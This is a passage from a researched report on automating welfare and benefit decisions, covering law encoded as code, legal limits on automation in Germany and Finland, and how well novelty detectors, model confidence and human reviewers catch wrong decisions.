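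Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly conclude that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. An agency can replace a vague term with a precise one that a program can apply, for instance by defining "reasonable excuse" as a hospital stay of three days or more. But the program would then refuse someone who spent two days in intensive care, and the agency would have changed the law for that person without going through the legislature.

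A written rule is not always suitable for automation. Robodebt's averaging formula was explicit and needed no judgement to apply, so restricting automation to fixed rules would have excluded it only if someone had first checked whether it was lawful.

An encoding with these gaps can still be used if a caseworker makes the decision. A Dutch city does this with Avola, a program that applies encoded welfare law. Legal experts check the encoding, and caseworkers use its output when they decide who is eligible. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners to map how the system could go wrong. The eight participants identified hazards including wrongful denial and people being unable to contest it, but the exercise did not measure how often these occur.

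### Programs that language models write

Encoding a statute by hand is slow and has to be redone when the law changes. A language model can draft the rules instead, and an ordinary program can apply them. The same facts then always give the same result, and a lawyer can read the code before anyone uses it. Aethis, which produced *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of nested exceptions, is piloting a rule engine for UK immigration in which solicitors still make the decisions.

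Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, tested the idea on 82 New York City benefits and services, using the BeNYfits benchmark. Their agent, ProADA, has a language model write a Python program for each benefit's eligibility rules. The program starts with no facts about the household. When it reaches a missing fact, it stops, a language model asks the user for it, and the program runs again with the answer. The agent finishes when it has a result for every benefit.

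The researchers used simulated households and scored the agents by F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "eligible" answers that are right, and recall is the share of eligible cases the agent finds. The benchmark has a representative set of 25 households, drawn from population statistics, and a varied set of 56. The researchers picked the varied set from 10,000 simulated households to cover as many reasons for qualifying or failing as possible.

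| F1 score | Varied households | Representative households | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.9 | 23.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o reasoning in words | 50.4 | 20.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o with ProADA | 50.4 | 60.8 | 55.6 |

Writing programs raised the average by 20 points, but all of the gain came from the representative households. F1 did not change on the varied set, which is closer to a test of unusual cases. On that set, ProADA wrongly approved fewer households than GPT-4o reasoning in words, but it missed more of the eligible cases (61% compared with 54%). One of the researchers did the agent's job by hand on 39 cases from the set and got 89.7% right.

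GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models write much better code, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the outdated scores. The models overlooked uncommon situations, such as children who live with their parents but whom nobody claims as tax dependants. A mistake in the code carried over into every later conversation. The agent also had no way to continue if a user answered "I don't know". Toles and colleagues advise against letting such systems make the final determination at any step.

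Coding errors are worse when the program still runs, because they are harder to find. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that three of the statements a language model translated into code in January 2024 ran and looked plausible but were wrong. Nobody noticed until the researchers were preparing the paper. A better model will make fewer such errors, but the agency will still have to find the rest.

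People make errors when translating law into code too. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) recounts how researchers encoded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language for legislation. Their version matched the government's calculator and exposed a rule missing from another encoding, OpenFisca. Having two teams encode the same law separately is therefore a useful check, because if the programs disagree on a claim, either the law is ambiguous or at least one program is wrong. The check fails when both teams misread the statute in the same way. None of the earlier projects the paper discusses had tested encoded rules against independent records of real outcomes across successive versions of the law.

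### Checking refusal letters in California

An agency could also use encoded law to check decisions made by people or other software. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried this on CalFresh, California's version of the SNAP food-aid programme. They took 50 cases from published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. OpenAI's o1 model translated the regulations and the agency's stated reason in each case into formal logic. A solver program then checked whether the reason, the outcome and the law could all be true together.

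In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's food aid because his income was too high for a one-person household. His monthly income was $2,678.41, and the limit used in the study was $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" without changing the explanation. The solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule as its source.

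Repeating this for all 50 cases gave 100 checks, and the solver was right in about 98% of them. It was worse at identifying the provisions behind a contradiction, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

However, the test was easy because reversing the outcome creates a far more obvious contradiction than most real mistakes do. No official would approve a claim on the ground that the income was too high, for example. The study shows that the method can detect a reason that contradicts its outcome, but not how many unlawful refusal letters it would catch.

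The San Diego case also shows how an encoded rule can omit an exception. The rule makes every household above the gross income limit ineligible. According to the appeal decision's summary of the law, households with an elderly or disabled member are exempt from that limit. Unless the encoding deals with the exemption elsewhere, a letter that wrongly refused such a household for this reason would pass the check. A letter that applied the right rule to the wrong income would also pass, because the solver does not check the facts in the file.

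### What German law leaves to officials

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, permits a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Ludwigs and Velling date the section to 1 January 2017.

An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, usually by stating that it "may" act. It has a margin of judgement when courts largely defer to its view of whether a term applies, as with an examiner's grade. German courts decide for themselves what most vague terms mean, so a decision can depend on a vague term without involving discretion or a margin of judgement. Section 35a alone would not reserve such a decision for an official.

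An authority that automates its decisions must also take account of factual statements by the person concerned if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not pick them up. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, added this duty to state law in the same words as the federal act. Someone would have to consider the explanation from the family who came home by ferry, even if the software had no field for ferries. The duty can only help people who know which fact matters and have somewhere to write it.

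German law has separate provisions for taxes and social benefits, which Birner (2023) examines alongside section 35a in *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*. These provisions allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. For benefit claims, the law therefore relies partly on referring cases to officials.

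Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code regulates the software that selects tax returns for review. Officials must examine the returns it flags and must also be able to select others themselves. The section also requires random examinations by the tax offices and regular tests of whether the software works as intended. The authority may keep the details of the selection secret if publishing them would endanger even-handed taxation. This secrecy stops taxpayers from working out how to avoid scrutiny, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the rules for gaps.

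### Finland's rule on case-by-case judgement

Finland has a broader test. Its 2023 reform, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023), allows an authority to decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do.

The second option suits the warehouse worker's case. An official could read the resignation letter and record that the father's stroke was a good reason to leave. Software could then calculate and pay the benefit. The official would spend time only on the question that needs human judgment, and would answer it without first seeing a recommendation.

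The companion act, Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), defines the rules that may control automatic decisions as those a natural person has drawn up in advance. This seems to exclude patterns a predictor has learned from past cases. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says it does not use learning AI in its automated decisions.

The companion act also requires an authority to

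- document its rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how it investigates each matter and avoids discrimination
- name the people responsible for quality and for dealing with errors
- correct without delay any fault that could affect a decision
- publish its decision to start using automation.

Staff who approve and maintain the rules have the same criminal liability as civil servants. This partly avoids the "moral crumple zone", because responsibility falls on them rather than on a clerk who sees only one file.

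Finnish law still allows automatic refusals. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, for example, says people can request a review of the Centre's automated negative decisions. Individuals must be able to request such a review free of charge, and software generally cannot decide the request. There are exceptions, and Finnish Customs has begun to automate some reviews, although it doesn't automate sanctions.

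The limit works only if the authority correctly decides which categories of claim never need judgement, and it must decide this before it has seen the unusual claims. Even a seemingly mechanical rule, such as stopping child benefit on a child's 17th birthday, needs judgement when the claimant's country of birth recorded only the year. Finland's documentation duties make such a mistake easier to trace afterwards, but someone still has to notice it.

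### Granting by machine, refusing by hand

Another approach is to limit how an automatic decision can affect the claimant. In *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". New Zealand's accident insurer and Canada's visitor visa models follow a similar rule.

The case for this limit is that it works even when nobody knows why a claim is unusual. An omitted exception, a gap in the flight data or an overconfident model can lead to a wrongful refusal, but under this limit the claim would go to an official instead. The agency only has to check whether the claimant is getting what they asked for, without deciding which claims involve judgement.

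A decision can be only partly favourable. If the Australian care tool awards someone 10 hours of help when they need 20, it grants half the care and refuses the rest. Restricting automation to favourable decisions therefore protects people only if any award below what they asked for counts as a refusal. Finnish law comes close to this in a different context. An authority need not offer the free review if an automatic decision approves the person's claim and the claim does not concern another party.

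The condition about other parties matters whenever there isn't enough for everyone. Giving one family the last flat on a housing list means refusing it to the next. Nowak's planner works within a fixed budget, so a household near the end of the queue could get no aid even though nobody had rejected it. Togo's Novissi programme, which Nowak cites, used phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The government's geographic alternatives would have missed between 55% and 67%. The model was the better option available, but a limit on refusals would not have helped the households it left out. AllotNet itself has been tested only on simulated people.

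Restricting automation to favourable decisions also doesn't guarantee that the official who refuses will examine the case properly. HMRC says its staff suspended Child Benefit for the parents it later cleared.

### The price of wrongful grants

The main objection to granting claims automatically is the cost of paying people who don't qualify. Suppose an average wrongful grant costs £2,000, a review costs £20, and reviewers catch half of the wrongful grants they see. Reviewing the automatic grants saves money only if

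wrongful share × 0.5 × £2,000 > £20

which means that more than 2% of them must be wrong. If an agency grants 800,000 claims automatically and 0.5% are wrong, it loses £8 million. Reviewing them all would cost £16 million and recover £4 million.

Fraud makes automatic grants riskier, because people can learn which answers lead to payment. If that raised the share of wrongful grants to 5%, the loss would be £80 million. An agency could watch for such a rise by reviewing a random 1% of its automatic grants. Those 8,000 reviews would cost £160,000 and find about 20 wrongful grants at the lower rate, but about 200 at 5%. The agency could also cap the amount of each automatic grant, or pay large ones in instalments.

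Claimants can suffer from wrongful grants as well. Someone who accepts a mistaken payment in good faith may have spent the money by the time the agency asks for it back. A demand for repayment is an adverse decision, so the same principle would require a person to make it.

### The case against deciding by prediction

These limits leave open whether an agency should base a decision on a forecast at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that it usually should not. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and deciding how to treat the person on that basis, as when a court detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

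One flaw is that an accurate prediction may not indicate what to do. Suppose an employment office has one training place and two applicants.

| | Chance of a job without training | Chance with training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Applicant B | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

A model that predicts who will find work ranks A first, perhaps with perfect accuracy, but the training would help B six times as much. More data on who found work would not correct the ranking, because the office needs to know what difference its decision makes.

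Other flaws are directly relevant to unusual cases. The people in the training data often differ from those the system later judges, and many social outcomes are hard to predict from any data. People also need a way to contest a prediction, and a proper appeal process uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save. The researchers argue that these systems therefore fail even by their own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

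*AI cannot predict the future* identifies 47 real applications from 387 news articles, reports and competition descriptions. It then checks seven published criticisms against the eight applications judged most consequential. The results are good evidence that the flaws occur in important systems, but they cannot show how common those flaws are in the other 39.

An official who doubts that a job seeker will benefit from training is also making a prediction, which may be less accurate than the model's. Wang and colleagues, like Green, put the burden of proof on the developer, and so may favour the official's prediction without good reason. Their argument is stronger when the agency can avoid making predictions, for example by offering training to everyone who meets a published condition.

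Wang and colleagues' argument is also narrower than its title might suggest, because it concerns forecasts of what people will do. Whether a claimant earned enough last year, or whether an injury came from an accident, is a question about the past. A model that estimates the answer may be wrong for the same reasons as other trained predictors, but it is not making that kind of forecast. An agency could accept the whole argument and still use such a model to approve claims, provided that a person decided the ones it did not approve.

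## Can a system recognise the cases it will get wrong?

If software can refuse claims as well as approve them, its mistakes can cut off an eligible person's income as well as waste public money. Referring claims to a human protects that person only if the system can calculate a signal, such as low confidence or distance from past cases, that picks out the claims it would get wrong. Researchers have tested such signals on tables of records, text and language models, and how well they work depends heavily on what makes a case unusual.

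### Strange cases and wrong decisions

A system can decide an unfamiliar case correctly and get a familiar-looking one wrong. A woman of 104 who applies for a heating allowance may be older than anyone in the training data, but a system that approves every pensioner below an income limit will still decide her claim correctly. The parent who came home by ferry lost the benefit because their flight record looked the same as that of a parent who had moved abroad.

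Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims, and a perfect novelty detector sorts them into familiar and unfamiliar ones.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,400 | 200 |
| Unfamiliar | 300 | 100 |

If the agency refers all 400 unfamiliar claims, officials review 300 correct decisions to reach 100 wrong ones. The other 200 errors are in familiar claims, so they take effect without review, even though the detector classified every claim correctly as familiar or unfamiliar.

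A system can sometimes allow for a missing fact if it has learned from checked outcomes that a type of record is often misleading. HMRC eventually cleared 59% of the parents whose payments it had suspended. A predictor trained on those results would estimate a roughly 60% chance that a similar claimant is eligible, and with the costs used earlier, Chow's rule would not refuse the claim automatically. But this works only after the same thing has gone wrong for many people and someone has recorded the right answers. A single case, such as a parent who couldn't board a flight because their child had a seizure at the gate, would hardly change the estimate.

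### The case against novelty detectors

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements will not fix the usual detectors. An agency wants to know whether a case comes from a different population. But distance methods usually measure whether the case looks unusual in the model's internal representation, and confidence methods measure the model's uncertainty about which known category fits. Training a model only to tell known categories apart does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

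In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its internal representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because it had not been trained to tell them apart. A standard distance score therefore did little better than guessing at ranking dogs as more unusual than images of the three trained categories (an AUC of 0.537).

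They found the same problem in text. BART, a language model trained to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. The researchers set the alarm so that 95% of familiar pairs passed. With confidence-based scores, more than 95% of pairs from a second collection, SNLI, also passed, as did more than 92% from a third, QNLI. The SNLI result may be less worrying, since SNLI uses the same three labels and a model can do well on it. But the task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so a model that keeps applying the old labels there is making a mistake.

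Li and colleagues also examine the obvious remedies:

- **Comparing several models.** As training data accumulate, the models converge on the same answers, even for inputs unlike anything in the data. Detection can therefore get worse with more data.
- **Adding a category for "something else".** A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else", detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
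- **Training the model to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most of their tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
- **Using a larger model.** The largest they tested still had internal representations that did not fully separate new images from familiar ones.

Estimating how common a record is doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples, a measurement averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A perfect description of the familiar cases treats values far from 0 in either direction as strange, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Treating higher values as stranger gives 0.92, but nobody can choose this better rule without knowing that the new cases will be higher.

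Only half of this critique weakens the argument for referral. An agency would often want an official to see a familiar but ambiguous case, even though Li and colleagues count flagging it as a failure because the case isn't new. The serious failure is the opposite one, where the model is confident about a case it has no basis for deciding.

### What theory rules out

Some of these limits are mathematical. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector trained only on familiar cases can learn to catch any kind of unknown case. They proved that it cannot do so in general if familiar and unknown cases overlap. The ferry family is an example of overlap, because its record could belong to either kind of claimant. They conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

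Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a new kind of claim can be impossible to detect even when its record could never be identical to an ordinary claim's. Any finite set of past claims has gaps, and the data do not show whether a gap would be filled by ordinary claims that haven't arrived yet or by a new kind of claim.

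A system can, however, learn to detect unfamiliar cases if they always differ from every possible familiar case by at least a known amount. Suppose that amount is £500 in monthly deposits. The system can then safely accept a claim if its deposits are less than £500 away from those in a past claim, and refer the rest, including the claim with £4,000 of funeral money. As past claims accumulate, they cover more of the familiar range, so the system refers fewer ordinary claims by mistake.

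These proofs show that a detector's success on one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee success on another. They cover every unknown population that satisfies their conditions, including contrived ones, so they don't show that a detector will fail on the claims a real agency receives next year. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a related proof that, for any single score, different populations can produce exactly the same distribution of values. An agency that monitors only one novelty score could therefore miss a change in its caseload.

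### Obvious and subtle novelty

Detectors do well on tables of records when the new cases are very different from the familiar ones. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared detectors on intensive care records from two American collections, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). They tested obvious novelty by treating one collection as familiar and the other as new, and subtle novelty by splitting a single collection by a characteristic such as age, with patients over 70 as the familiar group.

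The table gives the AUC for two of the detectors. An autoencoder compresses each record and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests the record is unusual. A normalising flow estimates how common each record is.

| Familiar patients | New patients | Autoencoder | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | The other collection | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| eICU, one ethnic group | Other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 0.611 |
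| eICU, over 70 | The rest | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| MIMIC-IV | The other collection | 0.998 | 0.874 |
| MIMIC-IV, one first care unit | Other first care units | 0.794 | 0.318 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | The rest | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Both detectors separated the two collections well, but did little better than guessing when the new patients differed by age. When patients were grouped by first care unit, the flow usually ranked new patients as more familiar than those from the familiar group. Some confidence-based detectors also did worse than chance on the obvious test in MIMIC-IV, because the underlying models were more confident about the new patients.

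The near-perfect scores may partly reflect differences in how hospitals record measurements, which are easy to detect and may not affect the decision. The poor scores on age may matter less than they seem, since a model trained on older patients could still be right about younger ones. An agency that knows its model was trained only on people over 70 can also refer everyone younger with a single rule, though it can only write such a rule for a difference someone has noticed.

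A detector can also flag an ordinary case just because it comes from a new source. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied cases of this kind, such as a new seller listing a familiar type of product. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a routine redundancy claim from someone whose employer has never appeared in the records. The system should decide that claim, but refer a claim of a type it has never seen.

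On one dataset of recorded gestures, a tabular foundation model had a median confidence of 0.98 on familiar types of gesture from familiar sources. Its median confidence was 0.51 on familiar types from new sources, but 0.76 on types it had never seen. A rule that referred low-confidence cases to an official would therefore have referred many familiar types and missed most of the new ones. Distance from the training data was a much better indicator of new types (an AUC of 0.867, against 0.177 for confidence), though it also flagged cases from new sources.

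Testers usually hold back random records, which hides this because the same employers appear in both the training and the test data. When Wu and colleagues replaced familiar sources with new ones in six tasks, all eight detectors lost between 5.2 and 15.8 points of AUC (on a scale of 100).

The proposed remedy is to remove whole groups from the past cases given to the model and measure how strange ordinary records from those groups then look. Those measurements become the baseline for judging whether a new case is strange. The method outperformed 16 other detectors across 14 tabular datasets. An agency could run a similar test with little effort by holding out all claims from one employer or local office.

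### Detecting shifts that do harm

A change in the caseload matters mainly if it makes the system less accurate. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried to detect only these harmful changes, without knowing the right outcomes for the new cases. Their method, CALD, works with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL.

1. Set aside some familiar cases with known outcomes, called anchors.
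2. Take a batch of 128 other familiar cases and record the model's predictions for them.
3. Briefly retrain the model's final layers to stay right on the anchors while contradicting its own predictions on the batch.
4. Record the remaining error on the anchors, and repeat with 50 familiar batches to learn the normal range.
5. Do the same with a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if the anchor error is below the lowest 5% of that range.

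A low error is the warning sign because the model can change its answers on a batch that is very different from the anchors and still improve on them. When the batch resembles the anchors, the two training goals conflict, since changing the model's answers on the batch makes its answers on the anchors worse.

The researchers used 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Seven of the datasets were ordinary tables, the type of data most like an agency's records.

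| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Batches with an alarm, TabPFN | Batches with an alarm, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

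CALD detected the two harmful shifts fairly well. It also raised an alarm on nearly every batch for two of the five harmless shifts, including the one in the diabetes data, where the model had become slightly more accurate. A simple confidence score detected the harmful shifts about as well (74% and 100%), but it raised an alarm on every batch of Adult Income, where CALD raised none.

The other seven datasets were images or text that another model had converted into numbers. On the five harmful ones, the better of the two models raised an alarm on at least 99% of batches. An agency wouldn't know beforehand which model would be better, and TabPFN flagged only 19% of the batches in one set of tissue images. Across all 14 datasets, CALD still had the best balance between raising correct alarms and avoiding false ones among the methods compared.

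False alarms are hard to eliminate because accuracy falls only if the new cases are of a kind the model tends to get wrong. CALD measures a change in the inputs and has no outcomes to show which cases those are. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the method for these results on known shifted data, which an agency could not do for a shift it hadn't yet seen, but they report similar average performance with a fixed setting.

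The main limitation of CALD for referral is that it tests whole batches of claims. If 1% of claims are unusual, a batch of 128 contains one or two, and an alarm wouldn't show which ones they are. The method is better suited to detecting a change in an agency's caseload, such as when a car plant closes.

It also can't detect concept drift, such as a stricter work requirement, if the claims themselves stay the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that without assumptions about the kind of shift, nobody can estimate accuracy on new cases from the inputs alone. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is that the link between facts and outcomes has stayed the same, but a new law changes that link.

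### Confidence that a language model states

An agency can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage and refer low-confidence cases to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 systems on 750 medical audits. One audit asked whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system had to search the patient's file, apply a clinical standard and give a verdict with its confidence. This task is reasonably close to an eligibility decision, which also applies a written standard to facts in a file.

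The systems' stated confidence only weakly predicted whether their verdicts were right. The probability that a system gave more confidence to a random right verdict than to a random wrong one ranged from 0.563 to 0.711. Error rates ranged from 16% to 26% across systems even on the half of cases where each system was most confident. More accurate systems were no better at giving their right verdicts more confidence than their wrong ones.

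The effect on workload is clearest in two systems with almost the same accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (72.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (72.5%). The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested it on the other half. The system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with allowance for chance. People had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

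Converting the published rates to 1,000 cases shows where the errors went.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a reviewer | 392 | 296 |
| Accepted automatically and right | 475 | 590 |
| Accepted automatically and wrong | 133 | 114 |
| Still wrong after review | 39 | 30 |
| All wrong verdicts | 172 | 144 |

Sonnet 5 referred fewer cases to people than GPT-5.4 did and still let fewer errors through, because its confidence better distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Assuming both systems were as accurate on these cases as on the first half, referral caught about 59% of Sonnet 5's errors and 51% of GPT-5.4's.

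For this calculation, the researchers assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but nobody actually reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right 81% of the time. The target was also low for decisions about someone's income. With a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to reviewers, partly because no combination of system and reviewers could do better than the assumed reviewers alone.

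Comparing systems at a single target can also mislead. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's stated confidence was more informative. But meeting the target required human review of 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Systems tend to repeat a few round percentages, so an agency has few thresholds to choose from, and the nearest one that met the target for Qwen referred far more cases than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different percentages and met the target only when every case went to a person.

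Abstention is different from low confidence because it can itself be the correct verdict. In 150 of the 750 audits, the answer was indeterminate, usually because the file lacked the necessary data. In a benefits office, the next step after such a verdict might be to ask the claimant for a payslip. The headline accuracy figures combine these verdicts with yes-or-no ones, so they don't show how reliably the systems abstained when they should have.

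Testing whether a system can recognise its own errors requires trustworthy answers to compare against. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used a model to extract facts from police crash reports and estimated how much review the output needed. For all nine comparable facts, the estimate was lower when people judged the model's answers than when the researchers checked them against the existing database. An agency that treats its old records as correct could therefore send good decisions for review because the records are wrong.

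According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), pilots in regulated firms routinely report accuracy but almost never report how easy the errors are to detect, even though this determines how much checking the firm must pay for.

### Agreement between runs

An agency can also check for possible errors without a confidence figure. It can give a language model the same case several times, or with differently worded instructions, and refer the case for review if the answers differ.

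In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this with 1,200 questions that MPs asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign each question to one of 21 policy topics and compared its answers with labels from human coders. Yorke used eight configurations, each of which an agency might reasonably choose. One omitted worked examples, and another told the model to reason before answering.

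The configurations had similar accuracy, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but their answers differed on 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions with a complete set of answers. Two agencies using the same model in different configurations could therefore report similar accuracy but treat about a quarter of their cases differently.

Disagreement among the eight configurations was a useful warning, but their agreement did not reliably mean that the label matched the human coding. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders had given a different one. An agency that used the default configuration and referred every question on which the configurations disagreed would have caught a little under half of the answers that differed from the human coding. Running the default configuration five times without changes was even less useful. The label changed on only 65 of the 1,200 questions, while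 about 365 of the original answers differed from the human coding.

Yorke also tried scoring each answer from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and flagged any answer that scored below 0.99. The same threshold flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41.0% in another.

| Rule for referral | Share referred | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None (default configuration) | 0% | 69.6% |
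| Any disagreement among the eight | 24.3% | 79.0% |
| Score below 0.99, default configuration | 36.0% | 83.6% |
| Score below 0.99, model told to reason step by step | 0.9% | 68.7% |

In the default configuration the score worked fairly well. With step-by-step reasoning it was almost useless, because nearly every answer scored close to 1, including many that differed from the human coding. When the model reasoned first, Yorke's procedure could read the score at a point before the final answer, so this result does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. An agency could make the same mistake, and its referral rule would then stop working with no change in accuracy.

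GPT-4o is far behind current models, and sorting questions by topic is a different task from deciding whether someone is entitled to a benefit. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a system that an agency buys now would perform. The human labels are also open to dispute. When one MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the coders filed the question under law and crime. Five configurations agreed with them, and three chose social welfare.

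That question had two defensible answers, and the disagreement over it would have sent it to a person, which suggests that disagreement can help identify ambiguous cases. It is less useful if a model consistently misunderstands a category, because repeating the question will mostly produce the same mistake. The topic of public lands is an example. Coders had filed 60 questions there, and 440 of the 480 labels that the eight configurations gave those questions differed from the coders' choice.

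When a system works through many steps, evidence of an error may appear before the system fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language models. In 72% of them, the run contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases none of the models acted on it. Another language model annotated the runs, and because the sample included no successful runs, the figures don't show how often such evidence would cause a false alarm. They do suggest using a separate check to compare the draft decision with the documents, as well as asking how confident the first model is.

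### Which unusual cases get through

Current signals are most dependable when the record is plainly abnormal, as with the £4,000 of funeral money. A batch test has a good chance of detecting thousands of claims from a very different population. Low confidence and disagreement flag a useful share of the cases where the facts or the category could reasonably support two answers.

These signals are much weaker when a new group's records look ordinary, or when every version of a model shares the same mistaken pattern. They may or may not flag a claim like that of the remote worker ordered back to a distant office, since a model may answer an open legal question with complete confidence. No signal reveals a missing fact such as the ferry journey.

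Referral can therefore reduce errors, but an agency shouldn't assume that the claims it doesn't refer are free of them. It can check some of those claims at random, as German tax offices do, to estimate how many errors remain.

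## Do reviewers catch errors in controlled experiments?

Human review works only if the reviewer notices what is wrong, whether officials check every claim or only those the system refers. Agencies rarely know which of their decisions were mistaken, so they can't easily count the errors their reviewers miss. Experimenters can count them because they plant the errors themselves. They can also vary how common the errors are and compare people who see the system's output with people who don't.

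### Three reasons to miss a rare error

In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999) found that volunteers with a very reliable but imperfect aid followed some of its wrong advice and missed some problems it hadn't flagged. They did worse at monitoring than volunteers with no aid. The rarer the system's errors, the more often a reviewer is right to agree with it. In the earlier example of a million claims, someone who approved 80 files a day without reading them would be wrong only about twice a day.

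People become less vigilant when they watch for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of them within the first half-hour. In the example, only one file in 200 contains an error on an unusual claim, so a reviewer who reads 80 files a day would see one every two or three days and get few reminders to stay alert.

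The prevalence effect doesn't depend on tiredness. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Part of this change is sensible. Suppose some oddity in a file is ten times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. If half of all decisions were wrong, a file with the oddity would have a 91% chance of being wrong. If one decision in 200 were wrong, the chance would be under 5%, and a reviewer who let the file pass would usually be right. Passing all such files would keep the reviewer's total mistakes low, but the claimants whose decisions were wrong would not get them corrected.

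Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists saw the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

Finding a mistake in a benefits file, where a reviewer can compare dates or reread a letter, differs from finding a tumour in an image. Experiments on decisions about people are closer to this work, but most measure how closely people follow a system rather than how many of its errors they catch.

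### What a score does to the other facts

A risk score can change a decision by changing how risky the reviewer thinks someone is, or how much the reviewer cares about risk compared with other factors. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

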